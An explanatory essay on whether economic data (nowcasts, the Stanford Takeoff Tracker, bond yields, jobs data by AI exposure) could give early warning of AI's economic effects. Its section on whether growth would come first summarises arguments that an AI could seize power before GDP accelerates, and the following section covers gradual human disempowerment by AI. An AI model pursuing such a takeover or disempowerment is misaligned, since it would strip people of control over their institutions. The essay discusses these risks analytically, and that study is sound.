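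The Atlanta Fed has a rule against changing GDPNow's code during a quarter, and before the first quarter of 2025 it had broken the rule only once, in 2020. This time it published the original model alongside a version adjusted for gold trade. In mid-April the original stood at −2.2% and the adjusted version at −0.1%, according to investingLive's *Atlanta GDPNow growth estimate adjusted for exports and imports of gold* (2025). Economist Writing Every Day's *GDPNow* (2025) put the New York Fed's nowcast at roughly +2.6% at about the same time. After another poor trade report, the adjusted version ended at −1.5% (Mish, *The Final GDPNow GDP Forecast for 2025 Q1 is -1.5 Percent*, 2025). BEA's advance estimate was −0.3%. Correcting for gold had removed one mistake but still left an error of 1.2 points. The New York model, which had never moved much on the trade data, was further off in the other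 direction.

Anyone with a tripwire set at zero growth would have had an alarm on 28 February. Whether it was a false alarm has changed as the GDP figure has been revised. Continuum Economics' *Preview* (2025) of June gives BEA's second estimate as −0.2%. By September the official figure was −0.5%, and in the data that Brown charted in November 2026 it was +0.1%. The trade component had caused most of the fall in the nowcast, so Higgins knew where to look and had a corrected model within a week. In the Sahm alarm of 2024, by contrast, economists had to argue about immigration and labour supply using evidence from outside the formula. Publishing both the original and corrected versions of the nowcast was also a good way to handle a rule fixed in advance that had plainly gone wrong, because readers could see exactly how much the change mattered.

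### The figures lost in autumn 2025

A nowcast needs official figures as inputs. The US government shutdown that left October 2025 without an unemployment rate also delayed GDP estimates. BEA (2025) cancelled the advance estimate for the third quarter, due on 30 October. It published its first growth figure for the quarter, 4.3%, on 23 December, nearly eight weeks late, and raised it to 4.4% a month later. BEA also postponed the advance estimate for the fourth quarter from 29 January to 20 February (*GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025*, 2026).

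GDPNow cannot be relied on to fill such a gap, because it normally starts on a new quarter only when BEA has published GDP for the previous one. Its release calendar shows the first nowcast for the fourth quarter of 2025 on 23 December, eight days before the quarter ended. The Kalman filter handles gaps better because it can treat lost figures like late ones. It replaces them with its own forecast, but early in a quarter that forecast is no more accurate than assuming average growth.

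It is hard to tell how much the shutdown damaged the estimates themselves. The advance estimate of fourth-quarter growth was 1.4%, and BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* shows it revised to 0.7% and then 0.5%. Brown's chart shows 0.2%. The 0.9-point drop from the advance to the third estimate is larger than the usual revision of 0.6 points, but revisions of that size also happen in quarters with complete data, as in the third quarter of 2026.

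Private data can somewhat reduce reliance on government statistics. In the September 2026 newsletter, Berger follows the job market between official reports with weekly counts of unemployment claims, job adverts on the website Indeed, hiring figures from the payroll company ADP and an unemployment index from the polling firm Morning Consult. Only the claims depend on a government statistical programme. But each company can change its product at any time, and such changes can make the data less reliable, as happened with Google Flu Trends.

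### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects reports from doctors on the share of visits that are for influenza-like illness, meaning fever with a cough or sore throat. These reports take a week or two to compile. Google argued in its 2008 launch post (quoted in BuzzFeed News' *What If Google Can't Predict Flu Outbreaks?*) that it could count searches every day and so might provide "an early-warning system for outbreaks of influenza".

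Google's engineers published the method in the journal *Nature* in 2009. Let I be the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness and Q the share of searches that use a chosen set of terms. The model was a straight line between the two on a log-odds scale:

ln[I / (1 − I)] = β₀ + β₁ ln[Q / (1 − Q)] + ε

The hard part was choosing the search terms. The engineers tested each of 50 million common searches separately against 1,152 data points, one for each of 128 weeks in each of nine US regions. They ranked the terms by fit, combined them starting with the best, and stopped at 45 because adding more made the fit worse. Across the regions, the finished model had an average correlation with the CDC's figures of 0.90 over the period used to fit it and 0.97 over a later period held back for testing.

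These are excellent numbers, but many things besides flu come every winter. With 50 million searches to choose from, some were bound to fit by coincidence. Among the best matches were searches about high-school basketball, whose season runs alongside the flu's. The engineers removed such terms by hand, but they could only remove the ones that looked absurd. A term about colds or coughs might follow the calendar just as closely without anyone noticing. Testing on the held-back data couldn't reveal this either, because they covered another ordinary winter.

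The model completely missed the first wave of the H1N1 pandemic in the spring of 2009. The new virus was spreading at a time of year when the chosen searches normally fell. Google refitted the model that autumn. From August 2011, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in the winter of 2011–12 they were more than 50% too high. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes how the problem became public in early 2013, when *Nature* reported that Google's estimate of flu-related doctor visits was more than double the CDC's. Google changed the model again that October, but its estimates still appeared unreliable the following season, according to the paper.

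Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause of the model's overestimates than press coverage, which many people blamed. In June 2011 the company began suggesting further search terms to users, and by February 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". The model relied on how often people searched for flu, and these features gave them reasons to search more. The searches that tracked the model's errors most closely were the kind that such suggestions would encourage, such as searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold. Frightening headlines can also send healthy people to a search engine, which may explain part of one winter's error. But press coverage doesn't explain two years of overestimates, and the model hadn't overshot like this during earlier scares about bird flu and swine flu.

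For an alarm, the most important comparison is between Google's model and a projection from old data. From 2011 to 2013, a simple projection from the CDC's last published figures, adjusted for the season, had an average error of 0.311 percentage points of doctor visits, while Google's model had one of 0.486. Even three-week-old CDC data was a better guide to current flu levels than Google's daily estimate. But combining Google's model with the CDC projection reduced the error to 0.232, a quarter less than the projection alone, so the searches contained information that the official figures lacked, though they needed regular correction from those figures to be useful.

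Later models included that correction. ARGO, which a group at Harvard published in 2015, combines a year of past CDC figures with the current volume of about a hundred searches. Every week it refits all the weights on the most recent two years of data, so a search term that stops following the flu soon loses its influence. Google stopped publishing its own estimates that year. The lasting gain was a lead of a week or two, about what Google had first promised, and it lasted only as long as the CDC kept collecting its slower figures.

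### When the old relations change

Refitting helps after a relation between two series has changed, but an alarm for AI would have to work while the relation is changing, and that change may be what the alarm is meant to detect. Suppose firms replace some staff with AI and produce as much as before. In the data used to fit the model, falling employment nearly always went with falling output, so the nowcast of GDP would drop even though GDP had not. Labour-market figures caused 18.5% of the movement in the New York nowcast in 2021 and 2022, more than any other group of hard data.

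Job figures have already changed their meaning once this decade, for a reason that has little to do with AI. Berger remarks that the loss of 6,000 jobs in November 2026 would have set off some panic two or three years earlier. But unemployment fell that month, to 4.03%. Because immigration is low, the labour force hardly grows, and the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment from rising. A model fitted to years when the labour force grew rapidly would therefore produce too pessimistic an estimate from the November figure.

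The closest precedent for a technology-driven boom is more encouraging. In the late 1990s, computers and the internet raised American productivity, and both the Federal Reserve's staff and professional forecasters kept underestimating growth. Giannone and colleagues found no such bias in their factor model, which made no assumption about what productivity should be and followed the monthly figures up. Part of its success may come from those revised data, which already reflected some of the boom. Still, a mechanical model seems able to keep up with a new technology unless that technology changes how the monthly series move with GDP.

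It would also be a mistake to use such a nowcast as the baseline, because it takes in this month's orders, hiring and imports, all of which AI may already have changed. If AI raised all of them by 2%, the nowcast would rise along with GDP and the gap between them would stay near zero. (What GDP could reveal about AI at all is a matter for the next section.)

Language models might speed up nowcasting further, since they can read news reports and company statements on the day they appear, but they are hard to test. A model trained on text up to 2025 has probably already seen BEA's figure for 2019, so it may produce a good "nowcast" of 2019 only from memory. Testing the model on quarters that ended after its training data avoids this problem, but that gives only four new results a year, and the developers will have replaced the model by the time there are enough.

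One way to make use of broken relations is to watch the nowcast's errors. If a nowcast is equally likely to be too high or too low, ten errors in a row on the same side happen only about once in 500 tries. Such a run is good evidence that something has changed, but it doesn't show what. Collecting ten errors takes about three months with weekly flu figures and two and a half years with quarterly GDP. Google could have known by the end of 2011 that its flu model was off.

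## The Stanford Takeoff Tracker: twelve national series watched for an AI-driven boom

On 10 June the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a free website on AI and the American economy. Its Takeoff Tracker follows twelve national series for signs of a "takeoff" (explosive economic growth driven by AI). A fixed rule sorts each series into one of four grades of evidence, and the lab updates the grades monthly. The tracker therefore has indicators, a baseline and thresholds, but it doesn't specify a response or a rule for combining the twelve grades into one verdict.

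### From Nordhaus's tests to twelve series

The idea comes from Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, meant by "economic singularity" a boundary beyond which improvements in computing and AI feed on one another and growth keeps speeding up. The reasoning starts from a standard equation for growth:

g(Y) = α[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α)g(L)

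Here g(Y), g(K) and g(L) are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and g(A) is the rate at which technology makes each unit of capital more productive. The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1%. In a competitive economy it equals capital's share of national income. If the labour force is constant and effective capital grows by 10% a year, output grows by 4% when α is 0.4 and by 8% when α is 0.8. Part of the extra output then becomes new capital, so growth speeds up further.

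Whether α rises depends on how easily firms can replace labour with capital, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, capital takes a growing share of income as it gets cheaper, while below 1 its share shrinks and scarce labour holds growth back. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant labour force and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth becomes extremely fast only after about 70 years. Capital's share climbs long before that, so it might serve as an early sign.

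Nordhaus proposed six tests. One is whether capital substitutes easily for labour. The other five are whether these quantities are rising: productivity growth, capital's share of income, capital per unit of output, information technology's share of all capital, and productivity growth that the national accounts do not record. He concluded that "the economic singularity is not near".

In *Tracking the economic singularity*, the lab keeps the tests for productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share. It drops the elasticity of substitution because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain, and leaves out unrecorded productivity until it can supply its own estimates. It also drops capital per unit of output, because a measure that could rise or fall in a takeoff is no use as an alarm. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise, but the lab thinks it could eventually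 fall because each machine would produce ever more.

The lab then added output growth, energy use, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) and two "network-adjusted" capital shares. A network-adjusted share adds up what the owners of capital receive along the whole supply chain. For example, a dollar spent on a phone pays the shop, the factory, the chip maker and the mine, and at each stage some of it goes to wages and some to the owners of capital. If the share reached 100%, machines would be making machines without any human labour.

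| Group | Series | First reading, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Output | Neutral |
| Growth | Total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) | Neutral |
| Growth | Labour productivity | Neutral |
| Capital income | Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Capital income | Network-adjusted share, electronics | Neutral |
| Capital income | Network-adjusted share, highest of any sector | Neutral |
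| Information capital | Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Information capital | Software as a share of software and research | Mild |
| Information capital | Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong |
| Energy | Growth in primary energy consumption | Neutral |
| Energy | Growth in electricity generation | Mild |
| Interest rates | 10-year real interest rate | Neutral |

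### How a series gets its grade

The lab first arranges every series so that an increase points towards takeoff. It converts each share s to log-odds, ln[s / (1 − s)], which removes the floor at 0% and the ceiling at 100%. To the data from the start of the sample, usually 1997, up to 2019, it fits a straight line with errors that carry over from one period to the next:

y(t) = a + bt + e(t)

e(t) = φ₁e(t−1) + … + φₚe(t−p) + ε(t)

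The second equation accounts for the tendency of one high reading to follow another. Without it, an ordinary run of good quarters would look much rarer than it is. Ending the baseline in 2019 excludes both the pandemic and generative AI.

The lab then uses a bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by generating artificial data. A computer uses the fitted model to simulate a history, refits the model to that history, and uses the refitted model to simulate the years after 2019. Repeating this many times produces a range of values that reflects both ordinary fluctuation and uncertainty about the trend line. The lab compares the latest one-year average of the real series with the simulated averages. A result at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, one between the 20th and 80th as neutral, one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th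 as strong evidence.

Oddly, the lab centres the simulated range on the trend line's 2010 value and holds it flat from there, whereas an ordinary forecast would extend the trend line to the present. The lab argues that a series that had been falling should have to climb back before it counts as evidence of takeoff, and that a rising trend should count as evidence even if it merely continues.

This greatly affects the false-alarm rate. A series that rises each year by a tenth of σ, the standard deviation of its one-year average around the trend, will be 1.6σ above its 2010 level by 2026 even if nothing new happens. The cut-off for strong evidence is about 1.64σ, so the series has roughly a 48% chance of a "strong" grade, compared with the 5% that the 95th percentile suggests. Its chance of at least a "mild" grade is 78%.

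That is how capital's share came to count as strong evidence of an AI takeoff. It was already rising in the 1990s, and from 2000 it rose by nearly half a percentage point a year. The lab's launch note, *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), describes the series as continuing a "long-running upward trend". The other strong series, software and research as a share of business assets, has also been rising since before modern AI.

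For anyone who wants to know what AI has changed, the old trend is a better baseline than the 2010 level, because it comes closer to what would have happened without AI. The 2010 level can be defended, since a steady rise in capital's share leads to the singularity in Nordhaus's model, and a baseline that extended the trend would treat the whole rise as normal. But at half a point a year, capital's share would not reach 80%, the level at which growth in the simulation passes 20% a year, until around 2100. The lab could easily publish a grade against each baseline, which would distinguish a series that is high against 2010 but on its old trend from one that has left the trend.

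Information equipment's share has recovered to levels last seen in the early 2000s, after the dot-com boom, but no takeoff followed then. The lab also measures the stock at current cost, so higher chip prices can raise the share even if firms install no more chips. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, reports that the data-centre boom has pushed up memory-chip prices.

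The growth series have the opposite weakness and can miss large effects. Suppose one-year output growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, roughly in line with the American record from 1997 to 2019. Strong evidence then begins 2.5 points above the centre. If AI added a full point to annual growth, which would be an enormous economic event, the series would reach that threshold only about one time in six. The tracker's output series is designed to detect explosive growth, and a useful but ordinary boom would probably register as neutral.

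### How much of the reading could be chance

Two strong grades out of twelve sound like a lot. If the cut-offs worked as labelled and the twelve series were independent, each would have a 5% chance of a strong grade when nothing was happening. The chance of two or more is

1 − 0.95¹² − 12 × 0.05 × 0.95¹¹ ≈ 12%

If each series has a 20% chance of reaching "mild" or above, the same calculation gives about a 7% chance that five or more will do so, as the lab found in May. The first reading was therefore only somewhat unusual.

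But the series aren't independent. Output growth enters both productivity measures, so a year of strong output growth raises all three, and electricity is part of energy use. Correlation leaves the average number of false alarms unchanged, at 0.6 strong grades and 2.4 grades of mild or above, but long quiet spells alternate with months in which several occur at once. The table compares independence with two extreme cases, one in which the series are perfectly correlated within each of the five groups above but the groups are independent, and one in which all twelve series are perfectly correlated.

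| Result when nothing has happened | Independent series | Five groups | All twelve as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more strong | 12% | 19% | 5% |
| Five or more mild or above | 7% | 18% | 20% |
| Six or more mild or above | 2% | 12% | 20% |

The last row became relevant on 1 July 2026, when Stanford Digital Economy Lab's update moved the real interest rate from neutral to mild, leaving six series neutral, four mild and two strong. If the series are independent, this one change cuts the probability of a chance result from 7% to 2%, which a reader could mistake for a discovery. With five groups, the probability falls only from 18% to 12%. A series can also cross a cut-off by moving very little, as the Sahm rule's rounding problem showed in 2024.

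Both calculations still assume that the two trending series had only a 5% chance of a strong grade. Of the other ten series, three were graded mild or above in May and four in July. Ten independent series would produce three or more such grades 32% of the time and four or more 12% of the time. Judging by these numbers, the tracker has detected very little beyond trends already under way.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab similarly concluded that there was no decisive evidence, but it relied on judgement. A fixed rule would be better. The lab could simulate all twelve series together, keeping their past correlations, and publish how often six or more reach "mild" by chance. It has meanwhile renamed the project the Transformation Tracker and widened the target from explosive growth to a transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. The grading rule stayed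 the same. The launch note, which the lab reissued on 10 August, still gave the May reading.

### Whether growth would come first

A better baseline would not help if the danger arrived before the growth. Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that an AI takeover might happen before GDP accelerates, and that people who think about AI risk give economic growth too much weight. He criticized the researcher Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as AI that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast. He also criticized the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's use of output to define takeoff speed. Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

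Output that doubles in four years grows 19% a year, compared with a normal rate of 2%. A single quarter at that pace would raise the one-year average by about four percentage points and push the tracker's output series well past its cut-off for strong evidence. BEA would publish its first estimate for that quarter about four months after the acceleration began, so the tracker would detect it with most of the four years remaining. If output instead doubled within the first year, it would already have risen by about 25% when the estimate came out.

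Christiano expects the slower version because he thinks that before anyone can build an AI capable of taking over the world, somebody will build one that is slightly less capable but still extremely useful, and firms will compete to use it. Growth would therefore accelerate while people were still in charge.

The argument is weak where it assumes that useful AI will be visible in GDP. An AI system could be very good at hacking, persuasion or research, the skills that would matter in a struggle for control, long before hospitals, builders and ministries had reorganised around it. Events in 2026 fit this objection rather well, since AI's capability has run far ahead of its effect on output. Carollo and colleagues cite AI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the most famous problems in mathematics, as an example of AI speeding up research. In the same paper, they judge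 AI's effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far.

Seizing power is a different task from solving equations, and a long delay between capability and growth doesn't prove that a takeover would be completed during that delay. Kokotajlo's argument requires only that it could be. If that is right, rapid growth would still be a good reason for alarm, but normal growth wouldn't be reassuring.

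### Losing influence while output looks healthy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control to AI without a takeover. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The paper argues that this dependence is a large part of why institutions serve people's interests, alongside formal controls such as voting. As AI takes over the work, the dependence weakens. For example, a government that draws most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to worry about a strike. Nobody has to plan this, because each firm or ministry has its own sensible reason to replace people with cheaper systems.

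GDP could rise throughout, since it measures what an economy produces for sale regardless of who decides what to produce. Two countries could report the same output and growth even if only one of them was run by the people who lived there.

The main reply is that people would still own the capital and have the vote. A country where capital earned 90% of income could tax that income and pay everyone generously, and its citizens might have more time for politics than they do now. Kulveit and colleagues doubt these powers would last once nobody needed citizens' work. Oil states offer some evidence for both sides. Many governments that live on oil revenue are not very accountable to their citizens, but Norway built strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. The disagreement is over whether institutions that developed while governments needed their people would survive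 once governments no longer did.

The paper proposes ways to measure the loss. For the economy, these include AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions made by AI, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they include the proportion of widely consumed material that AI produces. For politics, they include the complexity of legislation, on the theory that people can't control laws that are too complex for them to understand.

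Most of these measures have no long official series, so nobody could estimate their false-alarm rates from past data, as one can for unemployment. Their definitions would also be hard to apply consistently from year to year. For example, if a manager approves 200 AI recommendations in a morning, it is unclear whether the manager or the AI made the decisions.

Capital's share of income is the closest measure of unintended AI influence in the Stanford tracker, but it is a poor one. It combines a pension fund's dividends with the profits of a company that no human really directs. It can also stay the same while people lose influence, if firms keep paying their staff but stop listening to them.

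Figures on AI adoption have a similar defect, because they don't separate use that gives people more power from use that takes it away. The US Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI. A yes could come from a clinic where doctors use it to check their diagnoses, or from a lender that lets it reject applicants without review. The lab's launch note goes a little further by using data from the AI company Anthropic to distinguish automation, where the user hands over a whole task, from augmentation, where the user works with the AI. This distinction helps in studying jobs but isn't enough for studying influence, since a person who works with a chatbot on how to vote may give up more power than one who delegates a chore like a tax return.

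### Interest rates as an earlier signal

Investors don't have to wait for growth to arrive before they react to it, so the bond market might give a warning years ahead. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expecting transformative AI should raise long-term real interest rates, whether the outcome is good or bad. People who expect to be much richer see less reason to save now. So do people who expect to be dead. In either case borrowers have to offer more to attract lenders. A standard approximation is

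r ≈ ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²v

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly probability of extinction, g is expected growth in consumption and v is the variance of that growth. The number γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With γ at 2, each additional point of expected growth adds 2 points to the interest rate, and a 1% yearly risk of extinction adds 1. The last term works the other way, because people who are unsure of their future income save more as a precaution.

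Chow and colleagues support the theory with yields on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When real rates there were higher, growth over the next 10 to 20 years tended to be higher too. They concede that these data points overlap and so aren't independent. They also add evidence from surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries.

Bond yields are useful indicators because they are available every trading day, are never revised, and reflect expectations about the future. But they measure only what investors believe. In the 2023 post that became the paper, the same economists noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or the market was badly wrong. Low yields alone can't settle which is true. If yields rose sharply, it would still be unclear whether investors feared extinction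 or expected riches, which would call for very different responses.

The theory has since been tested directly, and the result was the opposite of what it predicted. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tracked US government bond yields around 30 release dates for major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check that this wasn't luck, they compared the release dates with randomly chosen dates in the same years. The falls were concentrated around releases where the median forecast for the arrival of general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved earlier rather than later.

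In the simple model with γ at 2, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. It would be strange for good news about AI progress to do either, so Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI gains may go to wealthy households that save a lot and want safe assets, or the households that set bond prices may expect to lose out even while the economy grows. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also question whether falling yields mean lower growth forecasts. They argue that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower return.

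Other work complicates the link between AI expectations and interest rates. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall when a company releases a closed model but rise when it releases one that anyone can download. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the theory itself, because growth can mean better goods as well as more of the same ones, and a person who expects a cure for ageing in 2040 has a good reason to save for it. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that each household's share of the AI workforce will depend on its wealth when the technology arrives. In that model, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition for wealth.

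The real interest rate is a doubtful member of the tracker because the direction in which AI would move it is disputed. The lab counts a rise as evidence of takeoff, but the rate has on average fallen after model releases. The series' move to "mild" in July may have come from heavy borrowing to build data centres, government deficits or investors' hopes for AI, and the yield alone doesn't show which. The lab should probably drop this series, or at least leave it out of the count, for the same reason it gave for dropping capital per unit of output.

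### The Federal Reserve's list

Watching the steps that lead up to growth can also give an earlier warning. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, arranges public indicators in the order in which earlier general-purpose technologies affected the economy. Capabilities improve and costs fall, then firms invest and adopt the technology, and productivity and employment change only later.

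For capability, the tracker uses a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of software tasks that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours they would take a human expert. For cost, the tracker follows the price of computing power and the export prices of South Korean memory chips, since two Korean firms make about 70% of the world's main type of computer memory. These are the earliest signals on the list, and the METR measure is clearly about AI. But because it tests models, it can't show that anything in society has changed.

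Investment comes next, and attributing it to AI is already difficult. Spending by the largest technology companies includes a great deal that isn't AI. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's physical assets, because the company also owns warehouses. Official figures for computer purchases include ordinary office machines. Analysts can extend the pre-2023 trend and count everything above it as AI, but Soto and colleagues warn that this estimate gets worse over time as other changes also affect spending.

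Investment also counts towards GDP directly. Building a data centre raises output even if nobody ever finds a good use for it. Soto and colleagues find that software, data centres and computer equipment contributed meaningfully to American growth from 2025 to early 2026, though equipment imports offset much of this in some quarters. Data-centre construction could therefore set off a tripwire on output years before AI changed how anyone worked, and the signal could disappear when construction stopped.

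The tracker's last stage compares productivity in industries with high, medium and low AI exposure, a score for how much of the work AI can do. This works better than watching the national total, because a recession or a change in interest rates affects all three groups, though perhaps not equally. Productivity is growing faster in the exposed industries, such as finance and information, but it was before generative AI too. The three trends have stayed much the same over time, so a widening gap between them would be the new development to watch for.

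Soto and colleagues conclude that the United States is in a "buildout phase". They name three developments that might signal a broader shift: a lasting change in the job market for exposed groups, investment accompanied by higher productivity, and a wider productivity gap between exposed and less exposed industries. They give no numbers for any of these, so the list is still a dashboard rather than a tripwire. Someone could turn the third into a tripwire fairly easily by measuring how much the gap varied before 2020 and using that to set a threshold.

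In the July update from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, national output growth was still around its historical average, and neither measure of productivity growth showed a break from recent levels. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June, think the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI.

Workers' share of income is falling as capital's share rises, but so far this continues the old trend. To blame AI, one would have to show that the fall has sped up and that it is faster where firms use AI most.

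## US jobs data: payrolls, unemployment and young workers

Surveys and payroll records show each person's occupation, so economists can compare programmers with plumbers in the same month and the same economy. More than a dozen teams have made such comparisons since 2025, and they disagree about whether AI has put a noticeable number of people out of work.

The national figures show no sign of harm from AI. Unemployment was 4.03% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025 according to Berger, and the share of people of prime working age with a job held steady at 80.7%. If AI is doing harm, the affected groups are small enough that job growth elsewhere hides the harm in the national figures.

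### How economists score AI exposure

An AI exposure score measures how much of an occupation's work AI can do or is already doing. Most scores start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of about 800 occupations. In the most widely used score, which a group led by Tyna Eloundou published in 2023, each task gets a value called β. It is 1 if a language model alone could make the task at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' values. If a receptionist's tasks are answering emails (1), updating records (0.5) and greeting visitors (0), the score is 0.5.

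β measures what AI could do, and people may not use it that way. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a report from Anthropic, point out that β is 1 for authorising drug refills, though they have never seen Anthropic's model Claude do this. Their alternative, "observed exposure", counts a task only if it turns up often enough in work-related use of Claude. A task that users hand over completely gets full weight, and one that they do together with the AI gets half. If emails were the receptionist's only such task, the score would be 0.33 with full delegation and 0.17 with collaboration.

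The two measures differ widely in computer and mathematical jobs, where β covers 94% of tasks and observed exposure covers 33%. Programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have none. Observed exposure is slightly linked to official job forecasts, with BLS expecting 0.6 points less growth by 2034 for every 10 points of exposure. β alone has no such link. But observed exposure covers only Anthropic's customers, who use Claude heavily for coding, so it probably understates exposure in occupations that rely on other companies' products. β's weakness is that it reflects the language models of early 2023.

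Whether an alarm goes off can depend on which score is used to measure occupations' exposure to AI. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) counts new claims for unemployment insurance from highly exposed occupations. In September 2026, the three-month average was 49,900 claims with a score for potential exposure and 65,300 with one for observed exposure. Both counts come from the same claims, but only the one based on observed exposure would have crossed a threshold of 60,000.

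### Comparing exposed with unexposed workers

Economists use these scores in a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much an outcome changed in the exposed group and subtract the change in the unexposed group:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

Suppose unemployment rises from 3.0% to 3.6% among exposed workers and from 5.0% to 5.4% among unexposed ones. The estimated effect is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2 percentage points. Subtracting the change in the unexposed group removes the effect of a recession that raises unemployment equally in both groups.

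The method assumes that without AI both groups would have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful because the groups are very different. Massenkoff and McCrory find that the most exposed quarter of workers earn 47% more than those with no exposure and are almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among the unexposed, who are more likely to work in person. A shock that hits educated office workers hardest would instead raise unemployment more among the exposed, and could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI.

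Difference-in-differences also misses any harm that both groups share. If AI made everyone's job equally insecure, the estimated effect would be zero. The method can also underestimate harm when displaced workers move into unexposed occupations. A laid-off programmer who takes a delivery job may keep someone else from getting it, which raises unemployment in the unexposed group and narrows the gap between the two groups.

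### Young workers on ADP's payrolls

The strongest evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. It includes only firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a client joining or leaving ADP isn't mistaken for hiring or firing. This leaves 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. The paper ranks occupations by β, divides them into five groups and follows employment in each group by age.

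The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes monthly updates of these figures. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Employment across all ages has grown in both groups, by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that by June 2026, young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other occupations. It had fallen 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and risen 10% in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

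Totals can be healthy despite a shortfall of 19% because the affected group is small. The lab's sample had 4.6 million workers in November 2022, and 7.4% of them were aged 22 to 25. About 57% of workers that age, or about 194,000 people, were in the two most exposed groups. A gap of 21 percentage points between a fall of 11% and a rise of 10% comes to about 41,000 jobs, less than 1% of the sample.

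Two details point towards AI. First, employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, so a general slump in office work can't be the whole explanation. Second, young workers' employment growth is about 10 percentage points lower where the share of Claude use that hands over whole tasks is one standard deviation higher, while collaborative use has no significant link with their employment.

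The 19% shortfall is not a national figure, because the ADP sample contains too many large firms and too many people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind that in the least exposed by 13.2 points in the ADP data, but by 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey's 95% confidence interval runs from 5.5 points behind to 1.1 points ahead, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues find most of the discrepancy in education, health care and public administration, and attribute part of it to revised population weights in the survey.

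The ADP series was also slow as an alarm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published the pattern in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Their early versions emphasised estimates adjusted for shocks to each firm, which showed a relative decline of 13% and later 16%. They have since switched to the simpler 19% measure, partly because the adjusted estimates became more sensitive to technical choices after they improved the data. Researchers should switch when they find a better measure, but if the measure is a tripwire, switching could determine whether the response happens.

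### The one-point limit

Massenkoff and McCrory look at unemployment instead of jobs. They use the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to compare the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with workers who have no exposure. Unemployment has risen slightly more in the exposed group since ChatGPT's release, but they can't distinguish the difference from zero.

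They estimate that their method could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. The exposed group is a quarter of the US labour force, or about 42.5 million people, so some 400,000 of them could lose their jobs to AI without the comparison showing it. Unemployment in the group is normally about 3%, so this would increase the number out of work by about a third.

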